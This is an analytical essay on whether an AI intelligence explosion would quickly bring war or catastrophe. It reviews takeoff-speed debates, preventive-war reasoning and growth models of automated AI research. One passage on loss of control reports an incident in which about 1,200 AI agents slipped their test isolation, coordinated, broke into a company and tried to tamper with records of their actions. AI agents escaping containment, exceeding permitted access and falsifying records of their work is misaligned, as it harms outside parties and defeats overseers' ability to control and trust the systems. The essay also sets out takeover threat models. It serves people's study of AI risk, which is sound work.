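# Would an intelligence explosion quickly lead to war or another catastrophe?

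## What the claim says and how its steps fit together

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical burst of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) in which AI systems build better AI systems, and advances that would otherwise take years take months or less. Mathematicians and computer scientists have written about the possibility since the 1950s. Some later writers predict that a large war, or another disaster on that scale, would follow within months or a few years. This prediction combines a claim about how fast machines could improve with a claim about what people and machines would do in the meantime, and someone can accept either claim and doubt the other.

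For most of its history, the idea concerned machines that nobody was close to building. Now OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as Toner, Beers and colleagues note in *When AI Builds AI* (2026). The report came out of a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Spelled out, the claim is a chain of four events:

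1. AI systems automate AI research. They, and no longer people, do the research and engineering that produce their successors.
2. Superintelligence arrives: AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.
3. Somebody turns superintelligence into usable military or economic power.
4. Catastrophe follows, which here means war between great powers, another event that kills on a comparable scale, or a lasting loss of human control over AI.

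Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes nearly the whole chain in a few sentences of *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In his account, automated AI research produces superintelligence, which makes "dramatic leaps across other fields of science and technology within years". An industrial explosion follows, and superintelligence would probably bring a decisive military advantage. Even in this very confident version, the step from superintelligence to a transformed industry takes some time, as "within years" implies.

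Writers use "takeoff" to mean the period between AI that roughly matches human researchers and AI that far surpasses them. They call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts, though the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Paul Christiano each define its speed differently.

### Good's argument, and the clock it lacks

The link from automated research to superintelligence goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He added that the machine would be the last invention people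 need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The novelist Vernor Vinge quoted this proviso in *Technological Singularity*.

Alan Turing expected something similar before Good did. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes his 1951 remark that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Good published a looser version of his own claim a few years before the famous one. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he foresaw an "explosive development in science", by which he meant far faster than any science had ever moved. Medicine would make "giant strides every month". He guessed that this would happen in 1978. His later paper gave better than even odds of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without one, which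 counts against his predictions of when the first such machine would appear but leaves open how fast progress would be afterwards.

In his 1962 essay, Good already worried that several machines might come into conflict, so he wanted a single machine, sooner or later, under the control of the United Nations. He then cheerfully supposed that an American and a Russian machine would hold a summit conference and decide to merge.

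Good's argument gives a reason to expect each machine to surpass the last, but it doesn't specify how long each one takes to build. The philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out as premises in *The Singularity* (2010). In his version, human-level AI leads "soon after" to AI beyond the most intelligent human, and that leads "soon after" to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. These premises are compatible with several timescales. Chalmers stipulated that "soon after" means within decades, but he also thought "within years" a reasonable reading, and he mentioned people who would say days for the last step.

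Chalmers separates this from an argument about speed, which does include a timescale. He quotes a 1996 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky supposes that computing speed doubles with every two years of work and that machines take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. Infinite speed is physically impossible, and Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing the estimate. But the example shows that for a takeoff to be short, each round of improvement has to take less time than the one before or improve the machines by a good deal more.

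The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good's reasoning tacitly relies on repetition, with one system building a second, which builds a third. He calls the time each of these steps takes the generation time. A year holds four generations if each takes three months, and fifty-two if each takes a week. The training run for a leading AI system can currently take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. The paper's twenty-two authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

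Most people picture an intelligence explosion as a software loop. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes this loop as AI improving algorithms, data and training methods, which yields better AI, which improves them again. Forethought thinks two other loops could also drive an explosion, but the software loop is the fastest because, as Chan and colleagues observe, a company can use an improved system for the next round of research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

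Whether the software loop speeds up or dies away depends on the returns to research effort, which economists write as *r*. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and nothing else gets in the way, but dies away if *r* is below 1, because good ideas become harder to find faster than the machines improve at finding them.

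So the first link in the chain can fail outright, and not just run slow. Participants at the Georgetown workshop kept talking past one another on this, and Toner and colleagues traced the trouble to different mental pictures of what automation does:

- In the explosion picture, AI systems do an ever larger share of the research and the boost to productivity goes from 20% to tenfold to a thousandfold.
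- In the "fizzle", automation spreads just as widely, but each round of research yields too little to keep the gains compounding, and AI capabilities level off early.
- A picture named after Amdahl's law, a rule about bottlenecks in computing, has AI writing the code and running the experiments while progress waits on work that AI cannot do, such as devising whole research programmes.
- In the "expanding pie", human researchers keep discovering new kinds of contribution that progress requires and machines cannot yet make.

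The participants did not agree on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau, but they broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and worth preparing for.

### Three routes to catastrophe

Chan and colleagues describe several dangers that could arise if the loop does take off. These amount to three routes to catastrophe, which need very different amounts of time.

On one route, a state or company gets so far ahead that it can impose its will on everyone else, and it does so. Strategists call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. For this to happen quickly, automated research must soon yield superintelligence, superintelligence must soon yield usable power, and the leader must soon use that power. The lead must also last until the leader has turned superintelligence into power. If the leader is six months ahead and needs two years to turn superintelligence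 into weapons, its rival will have had superintelligence for a year and a half when the weapons are ready. One reply is Ord's point that self-improvement would widen the gap between the leader and a competitor a few months behind, so a six-month lead might matter far more than it does today.

Another route is an attack by a rival that wants to stop the leader from getting that far. Chan and colleagues write of "preemptive action", but the more exact term is preventive war, which a country starts because it expects to be much weaker later. Pre-emption is a response to an attack that seems imminent. Hardly any of the chain needs to have happened for a rival to attack. GovAI, the research institute where Chan works, writes in its summary of the same paper that "even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict". The rival only needs to believe that superintelligence is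 coming and that someone else will get it. It can form that belief before anyone has automated AI research, and it can be mistaken. The interval that matters then runs from when the rival's leaders become convinced to when they think it would be too late to act.

A war could therefore come before superintelligence, and could even prevent it. Chalmers includes nuclear war among what he calls defeaters, events that stop intelligent systems from using their capacity to build better ones. Toner and colleagues describe a possible future in which an enormous acceleration happens inside AI companies with few visible effects outside. A rival that cannot see the acceleration may never become alarmed, or may become alarmed too early because it has to guess.

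The remaining route to catastrophe is that humans lose control of AI or misuse it. This requires systems dangerous enough to do the damage, which may be well short of general superintelligence. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as hacking long before it does so generally, and that models capable of biological work could arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse. They also cite a recent containment failure in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to complete a hacking test in isolation from one another, coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This is evidence that humans can lose control of AI before superintelligence exists. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophe, since breaking into one company is far from a lasting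 loss of human control.

### How quick is "quickly"?

In this debate, "quickly" can mean months, one to three years, or about a decade. The difference matters because a decade would leave time for treaties, elections and new factories, while in a few months governments would have to rely on whatever plans they already had.

Whether war follows "quickly" also depends on when the counting starts. Suppose companies fully automate AI research at the start of 2030, superintelligence arrives at the start of 2031, and the new weapons it designs are ready at the start of 2036, after five years of factory building. If war breaks out that spring, it comes within months of the weapons, a little over five years after superintelligence, and over six years after automated research.

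Real starting points would be less clear than these because automation comes in degrees. Chan and colleagues concede that identifying exactly when an intelligence explosion has begun is "tricky" and leave it to future work. Two forecasters who both say "within a year of automated AI research" may mean dates several years apart.

If new weapons take five years to build, a catastrophe within one year of superintelligence cannot depend on them. It has to come either from a rival that anticipates the threat and attacks with the weapons it already has, or from means that need little new industry, such as cyberattacks or pathogens.

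Those two means differ in how well defenders can keep up. In cyberspace, attack and defence are both largely digital, so AI could speed up both, although slow human organisations may hold defenders back. In biology, as Chan and colleagues point out, a virus copies and spreads itself, while a vaccine has to be manufactured, distributed and given to people one at a time. Biology looks like the more plausible source of a mass-casualty event in the first year.

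The five years are an assumption, not anyone's estimate. Chan and colleagues give reasons to expect some delay: scientific experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains, and regulations may apply. Toner and colleagues add that an AI system excellent at AI research might need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error in the physical world, before it was good at anything else. Aschenbrenner's industrial explosion is a reason to expect a shorter delay, since superintelligent engineers and robots might build factories much faster than people do.

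A long delay postpones the leader's use of its advantage, but it also gives a frightened rival five years in which an attack might still work.

### Why the odds do not simply multiply

One way to estimate the probability of a chain of uncertain steps is to multiply the probabilities of its steps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI research becomes automated and each later step has a 50% chance if the previous ones happen: superintelligence soon follows, it soon yields usable power, and catastrophe soon results. The probability of all three is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 12.5%. People who think the whole story is far-fetched often have this kind of calculation in mind, and it is a fair corrective to treating a vivid sequence of events as a likely one.

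But the product is only right if each 50% is the chance of that step *given* that the earlier ones have happened. People tend to estimate each step by itself instead, and the steps probably share causes. For example, if AI systems turn out to learn new tasks from very little data, superintelligence would arrive sooner and would also become useful outside AI research sooner.

Suppose we are equally likely to live in a world where the steps happen easily, each with an 80% chance, or in one where they don't, each with a 20% chance. Each step on its own still has a 50% chance overall. But the chance of all three is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, which is 26%, about double the first answer. With stronger correlation it could approach 50%.

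The 12.5% also covers only the route in which the leader turns superintelligence into power and uses it. If an attack by a rival has a 10% chance, disaster through lost control or misuse has another 10% chance (both figures are again invented), and the three routes are independent, the chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is 1 − (0.875 × 0.9 × 0.9), or about 29%.

Independence is a poor assumption here too, because the routes share causes. The catastrophes would therefore tend to occur in the same possible worlds, which would lower the total probability of catastrophe. One route can also block another. A war that a rival starts in fear of superintelligence may destroy the laboratories and chip factories that superintelligence depends on, and a forecaster who multiplied along the chain would then count that outcome as a failure at the first step.

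## The early arguments for a sudden takeoff, and for a war before it

The best-known early writers on the intelligence explosion expected catastrophe soon after superintelligence. Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist, expected the catastrophe to come first, as a world war over whether to build superintelligent machines. Nearly all of these writers argued from analogies and growth curves because no system like today's existed. There is now some evidence about which of their assumptions were right.

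The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity" for this event. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the human era would end shortly afterward. He wondered what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" later, but admitted that he had only analogies to go on. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations at far higher speeds would leave us behind in the same way. This is a reason to expect acceleration, but it doesn't show that the acceleration would take only days, and some things can't be tested by simulation.

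Vinge argued that no government could prevent the singularity, though he did not predict a war. He thought every advance in automation brought such a large economic and military advantage that a country that banned it would only let someone else get it first.

### Yudkowsky's case and Hanson's reply

In *Hard Takeoff*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to work out what would cause the jump. He compared a bond that pays a fixed sum with one whose owner reinvests the payments. The first grows in a straight line, *y* = *mt*, while the second follows d*y*/d*t* = *my* and so compounds, *y* = e^(*mt*). Human brains stay roughly the same while they improve technology, but an AI that rewrites its own algorithms reinvests its gains. Yudkowsky concluded that such a process would either peter out or go "FOOM", his word for an explosion. He thought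 progress at a pace people could follow was unlikely, because it would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

One reader replied under the post that *m* can take any value. The system doubles about every ten years if *m* is 0.07 a year and every three and a half days if it is 70, so compounding doesn't determine how fast the system grows. Yudkowsky answered a similar complaint by saying that the human timescale is a tiny target among all possible timescales, much as liveable temperatures are rare in the universe. But an AI's growth doesn't start from a random point. As another reader objected, people do the early work of improving the AI, and it depends on the human economy for parts, which ties it to human speeds at least for the first year or so.

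Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect a jump. An AI that was improving too slowly to matter might take over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rent a large number legally. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times faster at improving itself, every later improvement would apply to the larger pool of computers. He also suspected that computers were already fast enough for high-grade thinking and that only the theory was missing, so the right program could run at great speed immediately. He expected the real explosion when an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject. In 2008 he was thinking of a takeoff lasting weeks or hours, though he declined to calculate a trajectory.

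His opponent in that year's debate, the economist Robin Hanson, agreed that growth might become very fast for the world as a whole, but doubted that one project could get far ahead of everyone else. In his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky*, which he brought into the debate, Hanson argued that stories of a local singularity assume a small group can advance a field of technology without outside help, while real technologies depend on advances made all over the economy. When he restated his position in 2011, he added that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. If one team has thirty insights that its rivals lack, the rivals probably have thirty that it lacks, and both sets leak to other teams.

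The two men also differed about what had to be fast. Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that an AI could go from unimportant to able to take over the world in about a week, an increase he put at sixty doublings of capability. Yudkowsky answered that there might first be some years of growth up to a critical point. He also wrote that his core argument did not require a one-week FOOM and would still hold if it took two years. Hanson pointed out that if others could see the AI after the first year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is "hardly unheard-of".

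The speed of a takeoff matters for the question of war because rivals would have no time to react to one that took a week, but could attack during one that took two years unless it stayed secret.

Five years later, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast the dispute as one about returns on investment in thinking. He asked each side to write down its curve for those returns and say which historical observations would refute it. Part of his own evidence was the growth of our ancestors' brains, which he took as a sign that the benefits of extra brain tissue had been rising, presumably because evolution had improved the wiring. A large brain uses a lot of energy, so natural selection would probably not have kept enlarging it unless the benefits of each addition outweighed the extra energy it used. That is some evidence against a limit just above the human level, but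 it doesn't tell us how quickly engineers or machines can find the next improvement. Hanson had made much the same objection in 2008, when he remarked that noticing a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't teach anyone to build a car.

### Bostrom's fraction

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom wrote the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

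Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. At first, people supply nearly all the effort, but the system's share grows over time. Bostrom calls the point at which the system supplies most of the effort the crossover.

What follows depends almost entirely on the denominator. Suppose the effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence, *I*:

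- If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long.
- If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, the growth rate is proportional to *I*² and each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 example.
- If recalcitrance rises as *I*², each doubling takes four times as long as the last.

Bostrom argued that recalcitrance might be low at the crucial moment because a project could be one insight short of success, suddenly get much more hardware, or let the system read the internet. But nobody had measured recalcitrance for a system that improves itself.

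Bostrom distinguished three speeds of takeoff, according to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He thought a slow takeoff was unlikely.

The speed mattered to him because of the leader's head start. Rival technology projects are often a few months to a few years apart. If a takeoff lasts days, the leader will probably finish before the next project begins its own, and could gain a decisive strategic advantage. If it lasts decades, competitors have time to copy, spy or catch up. A moderate takeoff could lead to either outcome.

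If two projects follow the same exponential curve six months apart, the size of the lead depends on how many times capability doubles in those six months. If it doubles every month, the leader is always 2⁶ = 64 times ahead, but if it doubles once a year, the leader is only about 1.4 times ahead. Even a 64-fold lead in capability does not mean having 64 times as many missiles.

### Thorstad's objection

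In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that sustained acceleration of this kind is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders, including Chalmers and Bostrom, have not given it enough support. One reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. Keeping the density of computer chips doubling on schedule took about eighteen times as much research effort in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. A single step that nobody can speed up can also slow a whole process. And more computing power often brings only small improvements. In chess, exponential growth in computing has produced roughly linear gains in playing strength.

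The best reply to the first point uses Thorstad's own figure. An eighteenfold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings. Chip density doubled about twenty times over the same period, so each doubling of effort came with roughly five doublings of density. That is well above the threshold of 1 at which a feedback loop accelerates. No explosion followed because the research was done by people, whose numbers grew slowly, rather than by the chips.

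The reply works less well against the rest of the objection. If a thousandfold improvement in chip density makes an AI only slightly better at research, most of the apparent return disappears. *Hard Takeoff* partly answers the point about chess. Brute-force search needs exponentially more computing for each step up in strength, while human players seem to improve steadily with extra study because they learn the regularities of the game. A better method may therefore avoid the poor returns of a crude one. Quantitative models are needed to judge whether AI systems would keep finding better methods quickly enough with limited chips for experiments, and Thorstad is right that the early arguments left this open.

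### What "slow" came to mean

Paul Christiano expected a smoother takeoff than Yudkowsky did. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make, so before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, someone will have very powerful AI that already changes the world. He thought it would probably take years to get from AI that could produce economic growth of 50% a year to AI that could produce 100%.

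Under his definition, which AI Impacts quotes, a takeoff is slow if world economic output doubles within some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

Christiano's slow takeoff is extremely fast by ordinary standards. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, while the world economy now grows about 3% a year and takes more than two decades to double. If the four-year doubling ran from 2030 to 2034 and the one-year doubling followed immediately, the world would produce four times as much in 2035 as it did in 2030. Four years is about as long as the First World War lasted, and less time than a US president and Congress typically need to negotiate, ratify and implement a major arms treaty. In Bostrom's terms, Christiano's slow takeoff would be moderate.

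The word "slow" has caused a lot of confusion. The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that Christiano's "slow" means smooth, and that a smooth takeoff could even finish sooner than a sudden one, because better AI is available to help along the way. In Tom Davidson's model, a smooth takeoff is also short. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expected about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

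Steady AI progress can also have little effect on total economic output until late. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* separates the part of the economy that AI drives from the rest. To use invented numbers, if the AI part starts at 0.1% of output and doubles every three months while the rest stays constant, total output rises by only about a quarter in the first two years, then quadruples in the third. AI improves at the same rate throughout, but this counts as a fast takeoff under Christiano's definition because output doesn't complete a four-year doubling before it first doubles within a year.

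World output is a late signal for predicting war, because a government that fears a rival's AI would probably act on intelligence reports or demonstrations rather than wait for growth statistics.

### A war before the machines

De Garis, who had worked on building artificial brains, took that fear to an extreme in *The Artilect War* (2005). An "artilect" is an artificial intellect, a machine vastly more intelligent than any person. He predicted that humanity would split over whether to build artilects. "Cosmists" would see building them as something like a religious duty. "Terrans" would think that artilects might exterminate us and that nobody has the right to take that risk. As artilects came closer to being built, the Terrans would decide that they had to attack while they still could, and the Cosmists would expect the attack and arm themselves. De Garis thought the war would come late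 this century and kill billions. He estimated the death toll by extrapolating from the rising death tolls of past major wars to a future with more powerful weapons.

The timing in this story follows sound preventive-war reasoning, but its account of the combatants is weak. Cosmists and Terrans are groups defined by their opinions. They have no armies, and they live in the same countries and sometimes in the same families. A Terran majority could ban the machines by law, while a Terran minority could protest or, at worst, turn to sabotage and terrorism. Killing billions would probably require each side to control at least one state with nuclear weapons, or one side to obtain an exceptionally lethal pathogen.

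A state that fears a rival's superintelligence need not be Terran, since it may be willing to build its own. States would then be fighting over who gets the machines, and de Garis's question of whether humanity should build them would have little to do with the war.

The trend in war deaths is poor evidence for de Garis's predicted death toll, since a couple of enormous wars dominate it and the great powers have not fought each other directly on that scale since 1945. But if two nuclear states did fight over AI, that toll would be possible with existing arsenals, without any futuristic weapons. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, because soot would block sunlight and crops would fail. Other researchers dispute how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

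Hanson had a better account of how such a fight could begin. In "Total Tech Wars", a post from the 2008 debate, he argued that people can see any big technology as a fight to the finish, and that a total war exists as soon as a substantial group believes it does. A large change gives hope to those who are behind and frightens those who are ahead. If each side expects the other to use the technology for domination, refusing to share it begins to look like self-defence. Taking the leader's point of view, Hanson wrote that he might grab a ring of unlimited power himself if he believed that whoever grabbed it first would become invincible and that no deal was possible. He accepted that others might kill him before he got there.

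Yudkowsky thought this self-fulfilling effect would occur only with technologies where sharing could keep the leader from dominating. He believed that with AI, a single discovery could enable one project to take over the world, regardless of any prior agreement. Reassurances would do little to calm a rival that agreed with him, though most governments in 2008 had never considered the question.

### What the 2020s bore out

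AI development has not matched Yudkowsky's picture of a small project on a midsize cluster. Leading AI systems need huge amounts of text and very large data centres, which is closer to Hanson's prediction that machine intelligence would come mainly from large amounts of content and computing power. Published research and staff who change employers have also helped several companies stay fairly close together. The idea that hardware was far ahead of theory looks doubtful too, because developers use nearly every chip they can buy.

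Hanson also got some large things wrong. He expected emulations, computer copies of scanned human brains, to be the most likely big disruption. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* cites machine learning's large lead over brain scanning as a point against him. He had also compared intelligence to the quality of New York, which consists of thousands of little things. But one broad training method now produces systems that can translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view of intelligence as a machine with a general function. Yudkowsky later conceded that deep learning had become general faster and earlier than in the picture he had defended against Hanson.

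Current systems can explain the textbook Yudkowsky had in mind and write research code, but none has yet set off an intelligence explosion over a weekend. This is evidence against a sharp jump at a low level of ability. It is weaker evidence against a later jump, because Yudkowsky meant an AI that could advance the theory about as well as the people who created it. The gradual arrival of useful but limited systems fits Christiano's argument better. However, world output has not yet doubled within a four-year period, so by his definition the takeoff has not begun. Christiano also gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

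De Garis was right that people would argue publicly about whether to build superintelligence, but the dispute has not divided the world into two armed camps.

By 2025 Yudkowsky had become more certain of disaster, but his argument relied less on a fast takeoff. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, because developers don't understand or control the goals that training produces. They decline to predict when this will happen. Their argument assumes only that somebody eventually builds a machine much more capable than humans, so it doesn't depend on a takeoff within hours, or even within two years.

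His view of secrecy changed too. In 2011 he said he would prefer AI projects to keep more secrets, since he felt slightly better about the outcome if one group pulled ahead. Now he and Soares want an international treaty that would stop the race and put all large collections of advanced chips under supervision. This is also their answer to Vinge's claim that bans on AI only ensure that someone else builds it first. Their answer is more plausible than it would have been in 2008, because inspectors can find a huge data centre much more easily than a program running in a basement.

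They would back the treaty with force. They think other countries should be ready to destroy a dangerous data centre if the country building it refuses to stop, even if that country has nuclear weapons. In de Garis's terms that makes them Terrans, though they want governments to enforce the treaty and to give clear warning first.

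## Models of how fast automated AI research could accelerate

Bostrom's fraction left recalcitrance unknown. Growth economists have an equation for how research gets harder as a field matures, and several researchers have applied it to AI in the past few years. Their models produce estimates measured in months. The arithmetic is simple enough to trace each estimate back to its assumptions, some of which are guesses.

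### From a growth equation to a feedback loop

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995. It helps explain an awkward fact about the twentieth century, which is that the number of researchers grew exponentially while economic growth stayed roughly constant. For AI software, it reads:

d*A*/d*t* = δ · *L*^λ · *A*^(1 − β)

*A* is software efficiency, or how much work the software gets out of a given stock of chips. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ accounts for researchers partly repeating each other's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and if it is lower, they get less than twice as much done. The exponent β accounts for easy ideas running out. If β is 0, a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. The higher β is, the faster that percentage shrinks.

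Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, δ*L*^λ / *A*^β. As *A* rises, this rate falls for a team of constant size, so a field can only keep it steady by hiring.

Automation changes where the labour comes from. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, *C*. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* = *CA*. The growth rate is then:

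δ*C*^λ · *A*^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, every improvement in software raises the growth rate. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, *r*, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. Ord makes the same substitution but works with the exponent of *A* in the equation for d*A*/d*t*, which is 1 + λ − β. This exponent, *p*, is above 1 exactly when *r* is.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the loop with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. The doubling after that takes four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. But if the next doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish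 in a month and a half. Ideas still get harder to find in this case, but the number of AIs grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and the toy model reaches infinite efficiency after eight months.

In general, with fixed chips and no duplication (λ = 1), each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before, and twice as many AIs share it. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, which is about what Eth and Davidson estimate for the recent pace, the results are:

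| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3 years 2 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 1 year 9 months |

At *r* = 1.9, the infinitely many remaining doublings would together take less than another month. Everyone in this debate treats the infinity as a sign that the equation must stop applying before the number of doublings becomes infinite.

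The table starts from the pace that human researchers have set, but full automation would probably begin with a jump. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a possible error of ten times in either direction, while the leading companies employ thousands. They base this on OpenAI's capacity to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) a day, and on a benchmark in which AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to a working day.

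That estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems, but the first one might cost far more. Eth and Davidson describe a case in which the AI has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, so 10 million copies do the work of a few thousand people. They expect the cost of running it to fall quickly, and guess that software efficiency might double every month or two once automation is complete.

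All the times in the table are proportional to the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling takes one month instead of six, ten doublings take about six months at *r* = 1.2.

Progress can be fast in the first year even if *r* is below 1 and each doubling takes longer than the last. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. That is a 32-fold improvement in 300 days, which Eth and Davidson think is perhaps similar to the recent yearly gain from software, better chips and higher spending combined.

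### Where the estimates of *r* come from

Nobody has yet observed AI systems doing all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so the estimates of *r* come from research done by people. If research labour grows and software improves at steady rates, Jones's equation implies that *r* is the rate of software improvement divided by the growth rate of research labour. Eth and Davidson apply this to algorithms of all kinds. The typical family of algorithms they looked at became 28% more efficient per year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7% a year. This gives an *r* of about 4, an estimate they say to treat with particular caution.

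Their other estimates, mostly from the research organisation Epoch AI, range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic puzzle, with a central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. They then raise the range to about 1 to 4, because these studies mostly leave out entirely new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training, either of which could as much as double *r*. Finally, they lower it to about 0.5 to 2, because the number of chips grew throughout the period the data covers, while the model holds it fixed. These adjustments are informed guesses and are as large as the differences they are supposed to settle.

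The estimates that Chan and colleagues use come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill wrote for Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Language models have the highest estimate and are the only field whose whole 90% interval, about 1.07 to 3.2, lies above 1. The wider of the other two intervals runs from 0.38 to 2.7, so it includes both an early fizzle and an explosion faster than any in the table.

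Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are poor. A count of language papers misses ideas from other fields. For instance, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, which owe a lot to computer vision. They suspect that including academic research would raise *r*, because academia has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies, so the same progress would have come from a smaller increase in effort. For output, they had only an average rate of software improvement and had to assume that it was constant.

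The growth of computing power probably biases the estimates upwards. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, which helps a lot in large training runs but not much in small ones. If such methods became useful only because companies kept buying chips, some of the progress that the estimates attribute to research was due to the added computing power.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't rely on papers, using OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient each year. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. If doubling both staff and computing doubles research effort, these figures give an *r* of about 0.96, a little below the threshold, before any correction for a fixed stock of chips.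 This estimate may be too low because companies borrow ideas from outside.

On this evidence, *r* could be above or below 1, so an explosion is plausible enough to take seriously but too uncertain to forecast.

### Seventeen months to a tenfold speed-up

The most prominent estimate comes from a paper by Chan and colleagues, which GovAI released on 28 September 2026. They conclude that if *r* stayed at the levels Ho and Whitfill found, and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster than today's within about a year and a half of AI research being fully automated. No company has fully automated its AI research yet. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision.

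The paper's supplement shows the calculation. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes 2^(−0.39), or about 76%, as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the estimated time better software currently takes to double training efficiency. Nine doublings take 17 months, and by then the growth rate has risen a little more than tenfold.

Those nine doublings would take about 40 months at today's pace, so software progress over the 17 months is only about 2.4 times as fast on average. Most of the acceleration comes near the end. On the same assumptions, the predicted pace becomes infinite less than two months after the tenfold mark, so the model must break down around the time its predictions become most alarming.

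The ratio of λ to β, *r*, determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between them. Jones's model normally keeps λ at 1 or below, because extra researchers duplicate work and get in each other's way. An average λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles what they achieve, but that figure may be due to noisy data. If we keep the same ratio, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months with λ at 1 and about 44 months with λ at 0.5. The same value of *r* is therefore compatible with a tenfold speed-up in anything from a year and a half to nearly four years.

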